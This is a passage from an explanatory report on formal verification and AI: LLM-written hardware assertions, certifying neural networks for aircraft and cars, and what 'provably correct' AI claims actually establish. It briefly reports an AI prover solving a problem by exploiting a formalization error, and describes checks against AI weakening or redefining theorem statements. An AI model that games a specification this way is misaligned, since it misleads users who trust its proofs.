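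Standard checks catch some of these mistakes. If the engineer had written the assertion as "if both ask, they don't both get access", the checks would have flagged it as passing vacuously, meaning that its condition could never occur. Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues (2026), in *Verify the Verifier*, a study of AI-written assertions, count a proof only if the tool can also reach the assertion's condition. The arbiter's assertion has no condition, so this check wouldn't help. The engineer would have to ask the tool separately whether both requests can ever arrive together, and notice that the answer "no" is unexpected. It is safer to prove that the circuits sending the requests satisfy the assumption, or at least to monitor the assumption during simulation.

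### What Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens sell

Three companies dominate the market. Cadence sells Jasper for model checking and Conformal for equivalence checking, and the corresponding Synopsys products are VC Formal and Formality. Siemens sells its formal tools in its Questa One range. Customers usually license these tools for a fixed term, often about three years, at privately negotiated prices.

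All three also offer ready-made checks, known as apps, for common problems such as wrongly connected blocks. An app generates the properties itself, so the user needs less expertise. *An Enduring Growth Challenge for Formal Verification* (Murphy, 2024) attributes about half of the reported use of formal verification to apps. Siemens promotes Questa One partly by saying that it includes every kind of formal analysis, so a team doesn't have to predict which kinds it will need or justify paying for one it rarely uses.

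For harder problems, chip companies hire specialists. One specialist, Axiomise, found more than 70 deadlocks (states in which a circuit is permanently stuck) in a processor design that others had already verified. Murphy considers outsourcing inevitable for complex proofs, but a conversation with Axiomise's chief executive prompted the article.

### How many chips work the first time?

The best-known figures come from surveys that Siemens' chip-software business, Siemens EDA, runs with Wilson Research Group. Murphy, citing one of them, says 30–35% of designs use formal verification. Growth has been slow. Siemens EDA's *Part 11*, a post on the 2012 survey, gives 19% for 2007 and about 32% for 2012, though the 2007 figure may include people who used only equivalence checking. According to Siemens EDA's *Part 9*, on the 2022 survey, the use of model checking with custom properties grew by 4.2%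 a year over the following decade, or about 50% in total. This kind of model checking is much more common on designs with over 10 million gates.

The surveys also record whether a chip worked the first time it was manufactured. Siemens EDA's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification* reports that 30–33% did in the surveys from 2010 to 2020, except in 2018, when 26% did. Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (September 2026) gives 14.4% for 2024 and 5% for 2026. Its latest sample had 604 participants, but 284 of them worked on reprogrammable chips, so the 5% represents about 16 of the other 320.

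A change in survey method may explain part of the long decline. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* says Siemens recruited respondents from industry mailing lists until 2022 and through a sample provider from 2024, and warns against comparing exact figures across the change. *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*, which promotes Siemens' products, calls the drop from 32% in 2020 to 14% in 2024 unprecedented without mentioning the new method. The drop from 2024 to 2026 is harder to dismiss, because the method stayed the same. The surveys don't establish a cause. More of the chips are now processors and AI accelerators that run complex software, and respondents also blame failures on firmware, power and security, which proofs about single circuits don't cover.

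### Assertions that compile, are true, and catch faults

Most chip teams now use some AI. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports that 82.8% of participants use it beyond pilot projects, though its definition of AI includes older kinds of machine learning. Only 9.0% have integrated it across their verification work. The most common uses are debugging, writing tests and analysing test coverage.

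For formal verification, the obvious job for a language model is writing assertions. An assertion that `gnt0` is always either 0 or 1 would compile, and the tool would prove it, but it couldn't catch a single fault in the arbiter's logic. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AssertLLM2*, measured these three things separately. They gave six language models the specifications of 83 open-source designs, checked the resulting assertions against a correct version of each design, and then tried the proved ones on versions with planted faults. These are the results for the three commercial models, all from 2025:

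| Model | Output that compiled | Compiled assertions proved true | Planted faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 22 of 30 | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 21 of 38 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 13 of 20 | 10% |

The middle column gives averages per design. Combining the assertions from three runs helped, but the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still caught only 18.5% of the faults. A vendor that advertised the figures in the first column would badly mislead buyers about those in the last.

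Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues tested a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, on four parts of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. They planted hundreds of bugs and kept 68 that the chip's own simulation tests had triggered without reporting an error. Tests can miss a bug they trigger because they don't check everything. For example, the tests for a block that generates pulses ignore any pulse that comes at the wrong interval, so they can't detect a bug that changes the interval.

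Claude caught 11 of the 68 bugs when it worked only from the documentation and signal names. It caught 41 when it also read a record of what the circuit did in simulation, pointed out anything that contradicted the documentation, and wrote assertions about those contradictions. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Claude wrote one set of assertions per block in the first version and a new set for each bug in the second. Still, evidence of what the circuit did seems to help a lot.

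Of the 167 assertions Claude wrote in the second version, 71 caught a planted bug and 86 were false even for the correct design. The researchers had the correct design, so they could discard the false ones automatically. A real project doesn't have one, so an engineer would have had to examine every failed assertion, and more than half would have been false alarms.

Most of the false assertions reflected OpenTitan's documentation and weren't hallucinations. In three of the four blocks, they accurately repeated a description that doesn't match the correct circuit. All 31 false assertions about one block came from a single sentence, which said that disabling a channel resets it, but the channel finishes its pattern first.

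### When AI copies the fault

A model can avoid many false assertions by reading the design's code, but then it may describe what the code does instead of what it should do. From the faulty arbiter, the model could correctly infer that if both requesters request access while the arbiter is idle, both get it in the next cycle. A model checker would prove that assertion, and the fault would look like a requirement. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a general risk of writing assertions from existing code. When Wu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the faulty code as well as the specification, it caught more faults in some designs but far fewer in some of the larger ones.

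The same risk makes some impressive results hard to interpret. *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis, 2026) plants 20 faults in a design and runs the AI's assertions on each faulty version. If the assertions catch fewer than 85% of the faults, the model gets a list of the ones they missed and writes stronger assertions. In six of seven designs, the assertions caught at least 90% of the faults, compared with about 10% in *AssertLLM2*. But the model had read the working code first, so its assertions could simply describe that code and would then flag any change to it. In a real project, the code it reads might already contain the bug. Planting faults is still a good way to find assertions that are too weak, and a buyer could ask any vendor to do it.

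Published results can also be hard to repeat. *Automated Multi-Line Bug Repair Using Model Checker Aided LLMs* (2026) describes trying assertion generators that others had reported using successfully on OpenTitan. The assertions passed or failed without any pattern, and the researchers went back to writing their own by hand.

### Choosing solvers and explaining failures

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tried to automate the choice of solver, which can determine whether a proof finishes. The solver Z3 ran out of time on three of their nine tests, while another solver, Yices, completed those three. Their selector is a fixed formula, not a language model, and uses features such as how much arithmetic and memory a design has. It picked the fastest solver every time and took about half as long on average as always using Yices. However, nearly all of the time saved came from one design, so the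 formula needs to be tested on many more.

Language models seem useful for explaining counterexamples, which can run to hundreds of cycles and dozens of signals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the right signals in all eight failures it was given, but its whole explanation was right in only three. It sometimes picked the cycle where things started to go wrong instead of the one where the assertion failed. With clearer instructions it explained six correctly, and it explained the other two only with hints written for those cases. An engineer can check an explanation against the counterexample, so a mistake wastes time but can't make a false proof pass.

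### Agents that run the whole process

Saarthi, an agent described by Zheng and colleagues, combines these jobs. It plans what to verify, writes assertions, runs the proof tool, uses the counterexamples to make repairs, and asks a person for help when it gets stuck. The large vendors are also releasing agents. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) lists two launches in February 2026, Cadence's ChipStack AI Super Agent and a set of agents for Siemens' Questa One. According to *UCAgent* (2026), Synopsys has also added AI to its verification tools, but the three vendors' AI features mostly speed up single stages. Harmonic's checks for Verilog compete with these products.

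The most thorough independent test of agents so far is about simulation, not proof. Qian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DVBench*, gave agents the specifications of 95 designs and asked them to build complete test environments. The best combination, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra, took about 16 minutes per design:

| Requirement | Designs that met it |
|---|---|
| The test environment compiles | 95 of 95 |
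| It accepts the correct design | 90 of 95 |
| It catches all ten planted bugs | 53 of 95 |
| It meets every requirement | 20 of 95 |

The agent caught 86% of the planted bugs on average, so the last row understates how well it finds bugs. To meet every requirement, it also had to exercise at least 90% of the design by each of four measures, which it did on only 35 designs.

Many of the bugs the agent missed are the kind that a proof would catch. One network filter was supposed to accept only packets with a certain type number. The agent tried various wrong numbers, but none that differed from the right one only in the last binary digit, so it missed a bug that made the filter ignore that digit. A model checker would have checked every number, if someone had written the property to check.

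AI is also writing more of the designs. *BEHAVE* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Terra produced correct code for at least 95.7% of the tasks on three established benchmarks and 85% on a harder one. Chip companies may soon have the same problem as software companies, with more new code than their engineers can check.

### Is the chip market a model for verified AI?

Companies selling verified AI can point to the chip industry as proof that businesses will pay for formal verification. Chipmakers pay for it because their failures are expensive and they bear the expense themselves, as Intel did when it had to replace its faulty Pentiums. When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, the harm often falls on the user, and the chatbot's maker can soon release a better model. Smart contracts and cryptographic libraries are more like chips, since a mistake in either can be costly before anyone has time to patch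 it.

Chips are also unusually easy to specify, because every wire carries a 0 or a 1 on each clock tick and engineers share a standard language for describing what should happen next. Even so, Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues found that OpenTitan's documentation contradicted its circuits in all four blocks they examined. A business document, such as a company's refund policy, is unlikely to be more precise than that documentation.

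After three decades, formal verification still only supplements simulation, which Zheng and colleagues call the dominant approach. They cite a 2024 survey in which the average chip project had more verification engineers than designers at its peak. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* warns that a finished product can fail even when every formal property passes, because of how its hardware and software interact.

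Chipmakers can afford all this work because they spread its cost over every copy of the chip, sometimes millions. Amazon's customers can likewise reuse one formal policy for many chatbot answers, but each answer still has to be translated into logic separately.

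## Can a neural network be certified for an aircraft or a car?

People decide what each part of a chip or a flight-control program should do, so engineers can try to prove that it does so. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples, so nobody decides what each part of it should do. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been working since at least 2020 on how to approve neural networks for use in flight, but its rules are still proposals. Carmakers already use neural networks on public roads, where the evidence of safety comes mostly from tests and crash records.

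### Where the requirements run out

Developers of aircraft software have to trace their code to requirements. A requirement for the whole aircraft, such as warning the crew if they are about to land with the wheels up, leads to requirements for one computer, then for a program, and finally to a few lines of code. An inspector can point to any line and ask which requirement it serves.

Now suppose the requirement is to find the runway in a camera image. Nobody can define a runway in terms of pixels, which is why developers use a network. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer give seeing in poor visibility as an example of a problem conventional engineering can't readily solve. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match those people gave for a large set of pictures. If the inspector points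 to a weight of 0.37, the developer can't name a requirement it serves.

The usual check on testing also fails for neural networks. Developers of the more critical aircraft software must show that their tests run every line of code. But a network's code is mostly loops that multiply and add, so a single picture can run nearly all of it, even if the network fails to find the runway.

The difficulty in certifying a neural network is that engineers can't predict its answer to an image it hasn't processed before. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, a page from the European standards body for aviation electronics, instead describes AI as fundamentally non-deterministic, but engineers can make a trained network give the same answer to the same image every time.

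### Component, process or vehicle

Companies use the word "certified" for assessments of quite different things:

| What an assessor examines | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A component | Does it do its job reliably enough? | A camera system that spots other aircraft |
| A development process | Did the company work in a way that prevents and catches mistakes? | Records of how engineers chose the training images |
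| A whole vehicle | Is it safe with everything installed? | An airliner or a driverless taxi |

Aviation regulators approve software only as part of an aircraft, its equipment or a modification, and they accept records of the development process as part of the evidence. In the car industry, a supplier may hold a certificate that covers only its development process. That supplier could still sell a network that misses pedestrians, so buyers should check what the certificate covers.

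### What mathematics can prove about a network

A network is made of many small units, such as this one:

```
y = max(0, 2a − b)
```

The unit doubles *a*, subtracts *b*, and replaces any negative result with 0. Suppose *a* is between 0.9 and 1.1, and *b* is between 0.4 and 0.6. The smallest possible result is 2 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2, and the largest is 2 × 1.1 − 0.4 = 1.8. This proves that the output *y* exceeds 1 for all of the infinitely many input pairs in these ranges.

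If the system reports a runway whenever *y* exceeds 1, it will report one for every pair in those ranges, whether or not the picture shows a runway. If *a* measures how bright the stripes in the picture are and *b* measures how much they curve, a motorway with fresh lane markings could give *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, and the system would report a runway there too. To rule this out, somebody would need to define formally which images show a runway.

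Even the ranges become less useful in a large network. Suppose a second unit calculates *z* = max(0, 2*a* + *b*), which lies between 2.2 and 2.8 for the same inputs, and the next layer calculates *z* − *y*. The result is always 2*b*, so it lies between 0.8 and 1.2. But a tool that keeps only the ranges of *z* and *y* must allow for the smallest *z* occurring with the largest *y*, and the reverse. It gets a range of 0.4 to 1.6, which is three times as wide, and can't prove that the result exceeds 0.5, though it always does. The false warning about the midpoint formula, in the section on established vendors, had the same cause. In a network with dozens of layers, each layer can widen the ranges until they are too wide to prove anything useful.

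An exact method splits each unit into two cases, one where the result is negative and becomes 0, and one where the result passes through unchanged. Each combination of cases is simple for a solver, but 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. For small networks, solvers can discard most of these combinations. In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett (now of &Truth) and colleagues proved properties of prototype networks with 300 such units each, built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. One property was that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within certain distances and speeds, the network never outputs an all-clear.

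An engineer can write that requirement because the ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, all distances, angles and speeds. A camera network may have a million inputs, each the brightness of one pixel. Vendors of verification tools for such networks therefore usually offer proofs of robustness, meaning that small changes to an image don't change the network's answer. Numalis, a French company, sells a tool called Saimple that does this with abstract interpretation, a more refined form of the range-based method above. Saimple can expose a network that fails to detect an aircraft because of a barely visible smudge. But fog changes nearly every pixel by a lot, so a proof about small changes doesn't cover it. Robustness also doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. If a network mistakes a motorway for a runway, the proof may only show that it makes the same mistake on every similar image.

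### What EASA wants in place of traceable code

EASA's approach is "learning assurance", which its 2024 concept paper on machine learning defines as planned, systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting component includes the network and the ordinary code that prepares its input and handles its output. It must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, work on data it wasn't trained on, and withstand foreseeable disturbances.

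The developer first defines the conditions in which the component has to work, called its operational design domain. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025), from the German Aerospace Center, treats this definition as central to the approach. For a runway detector, the domain might include daylight, certain distances and runways with snow on them. The developer then has to show that the training and test images represent these conditions. If only 40 of 100,000 test images showed snow, a network that failed on all 40 could still score 99.96% overall, which would hide a failure that might matter every winter.

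Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA's version is a W because it adds a second loop for preparing the data, training the network and checking the result before installing it on aircraft hardware.

This is reasonable, but it is much weaker than a proof. Judging whether images represent the conditions of flight takes expertise, and no checker can reject a bad judgement the way Lean's kernel rejects a bad proof. EASA seems aware of this. Aviation grades components by how serious a failure would be, with level A for failures that could be catastrophic and later letters for less serious ones. In the 2024 paper, EASA said it would at first accept no learned components at levels A or B, because there were not yet accepted ways to meet some of its objectives at those levels. For unsupervised learning, in which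 the training data have no labels, it would accept only level D. It also conceded that developers may not always be able to open the "black box", and would then need other protection against the remaining risk.

### Which rules are finished, and which are binding

None of the new documents written specifically for AI in aircraft or cars is a binding rule yet:

| Document | Status | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
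| EASA's concept paper, Issue 02 | Published in March 2024 | No, it is guidance |
| EASA's concept paper, Issue 03 | Proposed in June 2026 | No |
| EASA's AI trustworthiness specifications (NPA 2025-07) | Proposed in November 2025 | No, EASA plans its decision for 2027 |
| ARP6983/ED-324, for aviation | Draft, due on December 31, 2026 | No, and it will be an industry standard when finished |
| ISO 26262, for cars | Published in 2011, revised in 2018 | Voluntary, though carmakers often require it by contract |
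| ISO 21448, for cars | Published in 2019, revised in 2022 | Voluntary |
| ISO/PAS 8800, for AI in cars | Published in 2024 | Voluntary |

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but it applies to aircraft through the aviation rules. EASA wrote the November 2025 proposal in response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Public comments closed in March, and as of September EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) schedules the last of these areas, including aerodromes, for 2028.

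Issue 03 of the concept paper extends to what EASA calls advanced automation. It describes operations in which the human user may be remote or absent, and it also covers networks trained by reinforcement learning (EASA, 2026). Comments closed in August, so even the guidance on such systems is unfinished.

The industry standard, ED-324, is late as well. SAE, an American engineering standards body, and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it. Slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a target date of June 2026, but that has since moved to the end of December. In its annual report, EUROCAE (2026) calls ED-324 the first international standard of its kind. Its companion documents, including one on reinforcement learning, aren't due until mid-2027. In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026),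 a report on research that ended in 2024, still found uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence.

The car standards are finished, and each covers a different kind of safety problem. For a car that brakes automatically when its camera detects a pedestrian, ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken wire or a coding error that stops the brakes from working. ISO 21448 covers cases where the system works as designed but isn't safe enough, for example because low sun blinds the camera. ISO/PAS 8800 covers problems with learned components, such as training images that include too few people in wheelchairs.

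*Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace* (Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2025) quotes a statement in ISO/PAS 8800 that nobody can give detailed requirements that would make the risk from an AI system acceptably low. ISO/PAS 8800 instead offers principles for building a safety argument for each project. The developer starts with a claim, for example that the car brakes for pedestrians in its operating conditions, divides it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence and known doubts to each. Joyce and colleagues, who work for Critical Systems Labs, a consultancy in this field, recommend ISO/PAS 8800 to the aerospace industry as an interim solution.

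This is better than a checklist that nobody could justify, but it makes "follows ISO/PAS 8800" a weak selling point. Two companies could follow it with very different evidence, and a buyer would have to read their arguments to tell whose was better.

Car approvals also generally concern the behaviour of a vehicle or system, not the network inside it. In 2021 Germany's motor transport authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under a UN regulation that is binding in the countries that apply it. The approval covered driving in motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h, with a driver ready to take over. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, without prior approval.

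### Daedalean's long wait for a certificate

An aircraft company can agree with a regulator on how one particular product will meet the existing rules, without waiting for the new ones. Daedalean, a Zürich company founded in 2016, took this approach with a system that looks for other aircraft.

PilotEye, which Daedalean developed with the American avionics maker Avidyne, has three cameras, one facing forward and one on each side. A neural network searches their images for traffic, according to AIN (2022), an aviation news service. This is useful because birds, gliders and parachutists often carry no equipment that broadcasts their position. The system alerts the pilot, who decides what to do. Daedalean's version for helicopters is called Ailumina Vista.

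Daedalean also helped work out how regulators should judge such products. The company and EASA published a report on neural networks in 2020 and ran a second project together from July 2020 to May 2021. EASA's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* confirms that some of the findings went into EASA's first guidance on machine learning. Avionics News (2023) describes a similar project with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that produced a 140-page report on Daedalean's visual landing system.

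Daedalean was helping to shape guidance that would apply to its own products. A regulator can hardly write rules for a new technology without help from the people who build it, but objectives that suit one company's traffic detector may not suit another's landing system. Outside comments on EASA's proposals are a useful check on Daedalean's influence.

Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021 for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to an existing aircraft, and arranged for EASA to assess the system at the same time. In April 2022, both regulators issued documents setting out project-specific issues to resolve, according to a timeline from Daedalean. The expected date of approval then kept moving:

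| Source | Status or expectation |
|---|---|
| Warwick | Certification by early 2025 |
| AIN, June 2025 | Two of four audits complete, certification by the end of 2025 |
| AOPA, October 2025 | Still undergoing certification |

The earliest of these dates comes from Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, and the next from AIN (2025). In the last report, from AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, PilotEye's application was still under review. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, thought EASA's first AI approval might instead go to a system that warns pilots they are about to run off the end of a runway. When EASA (2026) summarized its AI work for Asian and Pacific regulators in September 2026, it didn't name any neural network that it had approved for an aircraft.

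If approval comes, it will be for a modest function. Both Daedalean products were aiming for level C, the highest that EASA had said it would initially accept. PilotEye supplements the existing ways of avoiding traffic, so if the network misses a glider, the pilot may still see it. That safeguard is weaker if pilots look out of the window less because they have PilotEye. EASA warns in the same summary that operators may trust such systems too much or too little, and that having a human "in the loop" is not enough.

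In August 2025, Destinus, a European drone developer that had put its plans for a hypersonic hydrogen aircraft on hold, agreed to buy Daedalean (AIN, *Drone Developer Destinus Buys Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Daedalean*, 2025). ASDNews (2025) reported in December that the purchase was complete, at a price of 180 million Swiss francs (about $225 million). The civil work is to continue, but the purchase also speeds up military uses, such as navigation without satellites and guidance for interceptors. Military drones don't need a civil certificate from EASA, so a company that has waited four years for one could easily find defence customers more attractive.

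Other vendors are at an earlier stage. EASA chose ten AI systems from 50 entries as finalists in what it called its first AI Olympics, in September 2026, but being a finalist doesn't mean a system is approved. One finalist, Kairós Aeroespacial's FOR-DEC AI, helps crews organize information and compare options, and leaves the decision to the pilot.

### Proof compared with 270 million miles

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, uses statistics about whole vehicles to argue that its cars are safe. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

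Waymo's crash record includes failures that a proof about a network leaves out. Crashes caused by dirt on a sensor, a bad definition of "pedestrian" or a misread road sign all count against the company, whether or not anyone foresaw the problem. The only specification of good driving needed is that the car doesn't hurt people. For a passenger, this record is far better evidence of safety than a proof that small changes in pixels don't change the network's output.

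Its main limitation is rare events. If failures happen independently at a rate of *p* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e⁻ᵖⁿ. This falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *p*, a company therefore needs about 3/*p* miles without a failure:

| Claim | Experience needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| The network misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 aircraft | 3,000 independent encounters |
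| Fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles | 300 million miles |
| Fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

Waymo's mileage is enough to give a clear result for injury crashes but not for deaths, which are rarer. American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, so at that rate about three people would die in 270 million miles, too few for a confident comparison. The last row shows the usual target for the most serious failures on large airliners. No manufacturer could do enough test flying to show that an airliner meets this target, so aviation has to rely on evidence about the design and how it was developed.

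Waymo's statistics also cover a series of past software versions, and somebody has to argue that the miles driven by old ones still count for the new one. Joyce and colleagues expect learned software to be updated every few months or even weeks, while conventional safety-critical software might go years without an update. An average can also hide a weakness in unusual conditions. In the same month that Fortune reported the 82% figure, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several of them drove into a construction closure. Waymo reported no injuries, so the incident would barely affect its statistics.

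Proof is probably most useful for the ordinary software around a network. Suppose a car's sensors report that the next 50 metres are clear, and its brakes can slow it by 6 metres per second every second. Ignoring any delay, the car can stop in time from √(2 × 6 × 50), or about 24 metres per second (88 km/h). A small conventional program could enforce that limit whatever the network's output, and engineers could prove that it always does. The proof would still depend on the sensors being right about the 50 metres. If a neural network interprets their signals, engineers can learn how often it is wrong only through testing and experience.

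## What do claims of "provably correct" and "hallucination-free" AI certify?

Aviation regulators expect developers to define what a component must do before presenting evidence that it does it. Advertisements for verified AI usually omit this definition. The table compares four companies' claims, in their own words, with what their products can establish.

| Company and wording | What the proof is about | Specification | Main assumptions | What a buyer might wrongly infer |
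|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon: "up to 99% verification accuracy" | Whether a chatbot's claim follows from a set of rules | The customer's policy, translated into logic | Language models translated the policy and the answer correctly | 99% of the verdicts are right |
| Harmonic: "The AI agent that proves software correct" | A Lean version of the customer's code | Properties that an engineer or the AI wrote | The compiler translated the code into Lean correctly | The software has no bugs |
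| Axiom: "formalized in Lean" | A theorem, with its definitions | The theorem's statement in Lean | The definitions have their usual meaning, and any added axioms are true | The published proof is right as written |
| Imandra: "Industrial formal verification for the age of AI" | A model of a program or trading venue | Properties of that model | The model behaves like the real system | The real system has those properties |

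Harmonic advertised its 2025 phone app as "hallucination-free". The claim fairly describes the Lean proofs behind the answers, because Lean rejects invented steps. But users asked their questions in English, and if the app mistranslated one into Lean, the user could get a valid proof of a different statement.

A buyer who concludes that an answer is right because its proof checks has to accept five premises: the formal statement matches the question, its assumptions hold, nobody has added extra axioms, the checker is sound, and the version it checked is the one in use. In mathematics, the first premise has caused the most public confusion.

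### Erdős Problem 124

In November 2025 Aristotle proved a version of Problem 124, one of more than a thousand problems by Paul Erdős that the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. The problem starts with a few whole numbers, each at least 3, called bases. If the bases are 3, 4 and 7, their powers are 1, 3, 9, 27, ...; 1, 4, 16, ...; and 1, 7, 49, .... The aim is to write other numbers as sums of these powers, using each power of each base at most once. For example, 6 = 4 + 1 + 1.

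Erdős asked whether such sums include every sufficiently large number whenever the fractions 1/(*d* − 1), one for each base *d*, add up to at least 1. For bases 3, 4 and 7, the fractions 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 add up to exactly 1.

This version has a short proof. Suppose all the powers are listed in order (1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on), and those before some power *x* make every number from 0 up to their total, *T*. If *x* is no more than *T* + 1, including it extends the sums to every number up to *T* + *x*. So it is enough to show that *T* is always at least *x* − 1. By the formula for a geometric series, the powers of each base *d* that are smaller than *x* add up to at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1). The fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1 over all the bases, so *T* is at least *x* − 1.

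Erdős had also asked a harder version in a 1996 paper with three co-authors. It leaves out the smallest powers of each base, starting with the 1s. For bases 3, 4 and 7, the list then begins 3, 4, 7, 9, and no sum makes 1, 2, 5 or 6. The question is whether these gaps eventually stop. The short proof fails at its first step here. The bases also can't have a common factor, because without the 1s, even bases, for example, would give only even totals.

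Aristotle proved the easier version. Vlad Tenev of Harmonic responded that "mathematical superintelligence is getting closer by the minute", according to Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*. Boris Alexeev, the Harmonic mathematician who had run the system, was more careful and said he believed the Lean statement faithfully expressed a slightly stronger form of the conjecture on Bloom's site.

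Mathematicians discussed the result in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a thread on the Lean community's forum. Kevin Buzzard wanted someone who knew the problem to confirm that nobody had already published a solution and that the formal statement was right, since Google DeepMind's Lean version seemed to have an issue. Bloom replied that the proof was correct and answered a question Erdős had asked in two fairly obscure collections from 1997. However, he considered the problem competition-level and thought it might have appeared in a competition, and so in Aristotle's training data. The problem had been open for nearly 30 years, but Bloom, who hadn't tried to solve it himself, doubted that anyone had seriously tried.

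Bloom also speculated that Erdős had meant the harder version and miswrote it in 1997. If so, the Lean statement matched what Erdős wrote but not what he meant, and comparing the two texts would not have revealed the problem. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, a page from its library of formal conjectures, now states the two versions separately. It credits the easier one to Alexeev using Aristotle, and in May 2026 it still listed the harder one as a conjecture.

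Harmonic's Aristotle had proved a real theorem, but the claim that it "solved Erdős Problem 124" was true of only one version of the problem. A worse case was Problem 480, which Aristotle solved by exploiting an error in the formalization, according to the mathematical physicist John Baez.

### OpenAI's October release

The same question arose on a much larger scale when OpenAI released its 722 papers on October 6, 2026. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted each group as one open problem. OpenAI says the model fully solved 63% of these problems and proved special cases of another 27%.

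Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Besides the three papers OpenAI withdrew, 14 needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level.

Two days earlier, Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) had given a much lower figure of about 22%, or 162 of the 722 manuscripts verified in Lean. The counts may differ because one is of papers and the other of problems, or because OpenAI was still adding certificates. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises further formalizations but gives no percentage.

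A missing comparison matters more for some results than for others. One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues point out that its Lean statement is only nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, so there is little room for a mistake. Many other subjects need new definitions. In the thread on Problem 124, Buzzard noted that Mathlib lacked two of the definitions needed to state the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, one of the best-known open problems in number theory. If an AI writes such definitions, a reader has to check them as well.

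A certificate for one paper also may not cover the results that paper relies on. For example, OpenAI's paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions (whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions) depends on two other new papers from the same release. No one had confirmed either of those papers when Leech and colleagues wrote.

*Proofs and Prompts* objects that OpenAI treated the problems as solved on the day of release, before mathematicians could examine the solutions. On this view, believing a result because Lean accepted it is still an appeal to authority. The case for waiting for mathematicians' review is strongest for the results that had no certificate.

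*LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) later reported a mismatch between one of the papers and its Lean version. The paper requires a two-dimensional simplicial complex, a shape built from points, edges and triangles, but the Lean version leaves out "two-dimensional". OpenAI acknowledges the omission in its documentation for the release. Such an omission makes a theorem stronger if the paper proves that *every* such shape has some property, because the Lean version then covers more shapes. It makes the theorem weaker if the paper proves that such a shape *exists*, because a three-dimensional example would then satisfy the Lean version.

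### Fixing the statement and reading it back

One defence is to prevent the AI from writing or changing the statement it has to prove. A person writes the theorem in one file, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and the AI submits its solution in another. A program then checks that the submission proves exactly that theorem. Lean's public leaderboard accepts solutions this way, with a program called comparator. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, also stores its target statements, checks submissions in isolation and allows only the three standard axioms.

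This catches an AI that weakens the theorem or redefines one of its terms to make the proof easier. It can't catch a mistake that was in the file from the beginning, as in Problem 480. Such mistakes are common enough that Harmonic had to correct many statements in MiniF2F, the set of competition problems on which it tested an early version of Aristotle. Several had become trivial or impossible in translation to Lean. OpenFrontiers has two AI reviewers test each statement.

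Another defence is to translate the Lean statement back into plain language. Naskręcki (2026), in *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, gives a bad translation of "every prime greater than 2 is odd":

```
theorem primes_are_odd (p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) (h : p = 4) : Odd p
```

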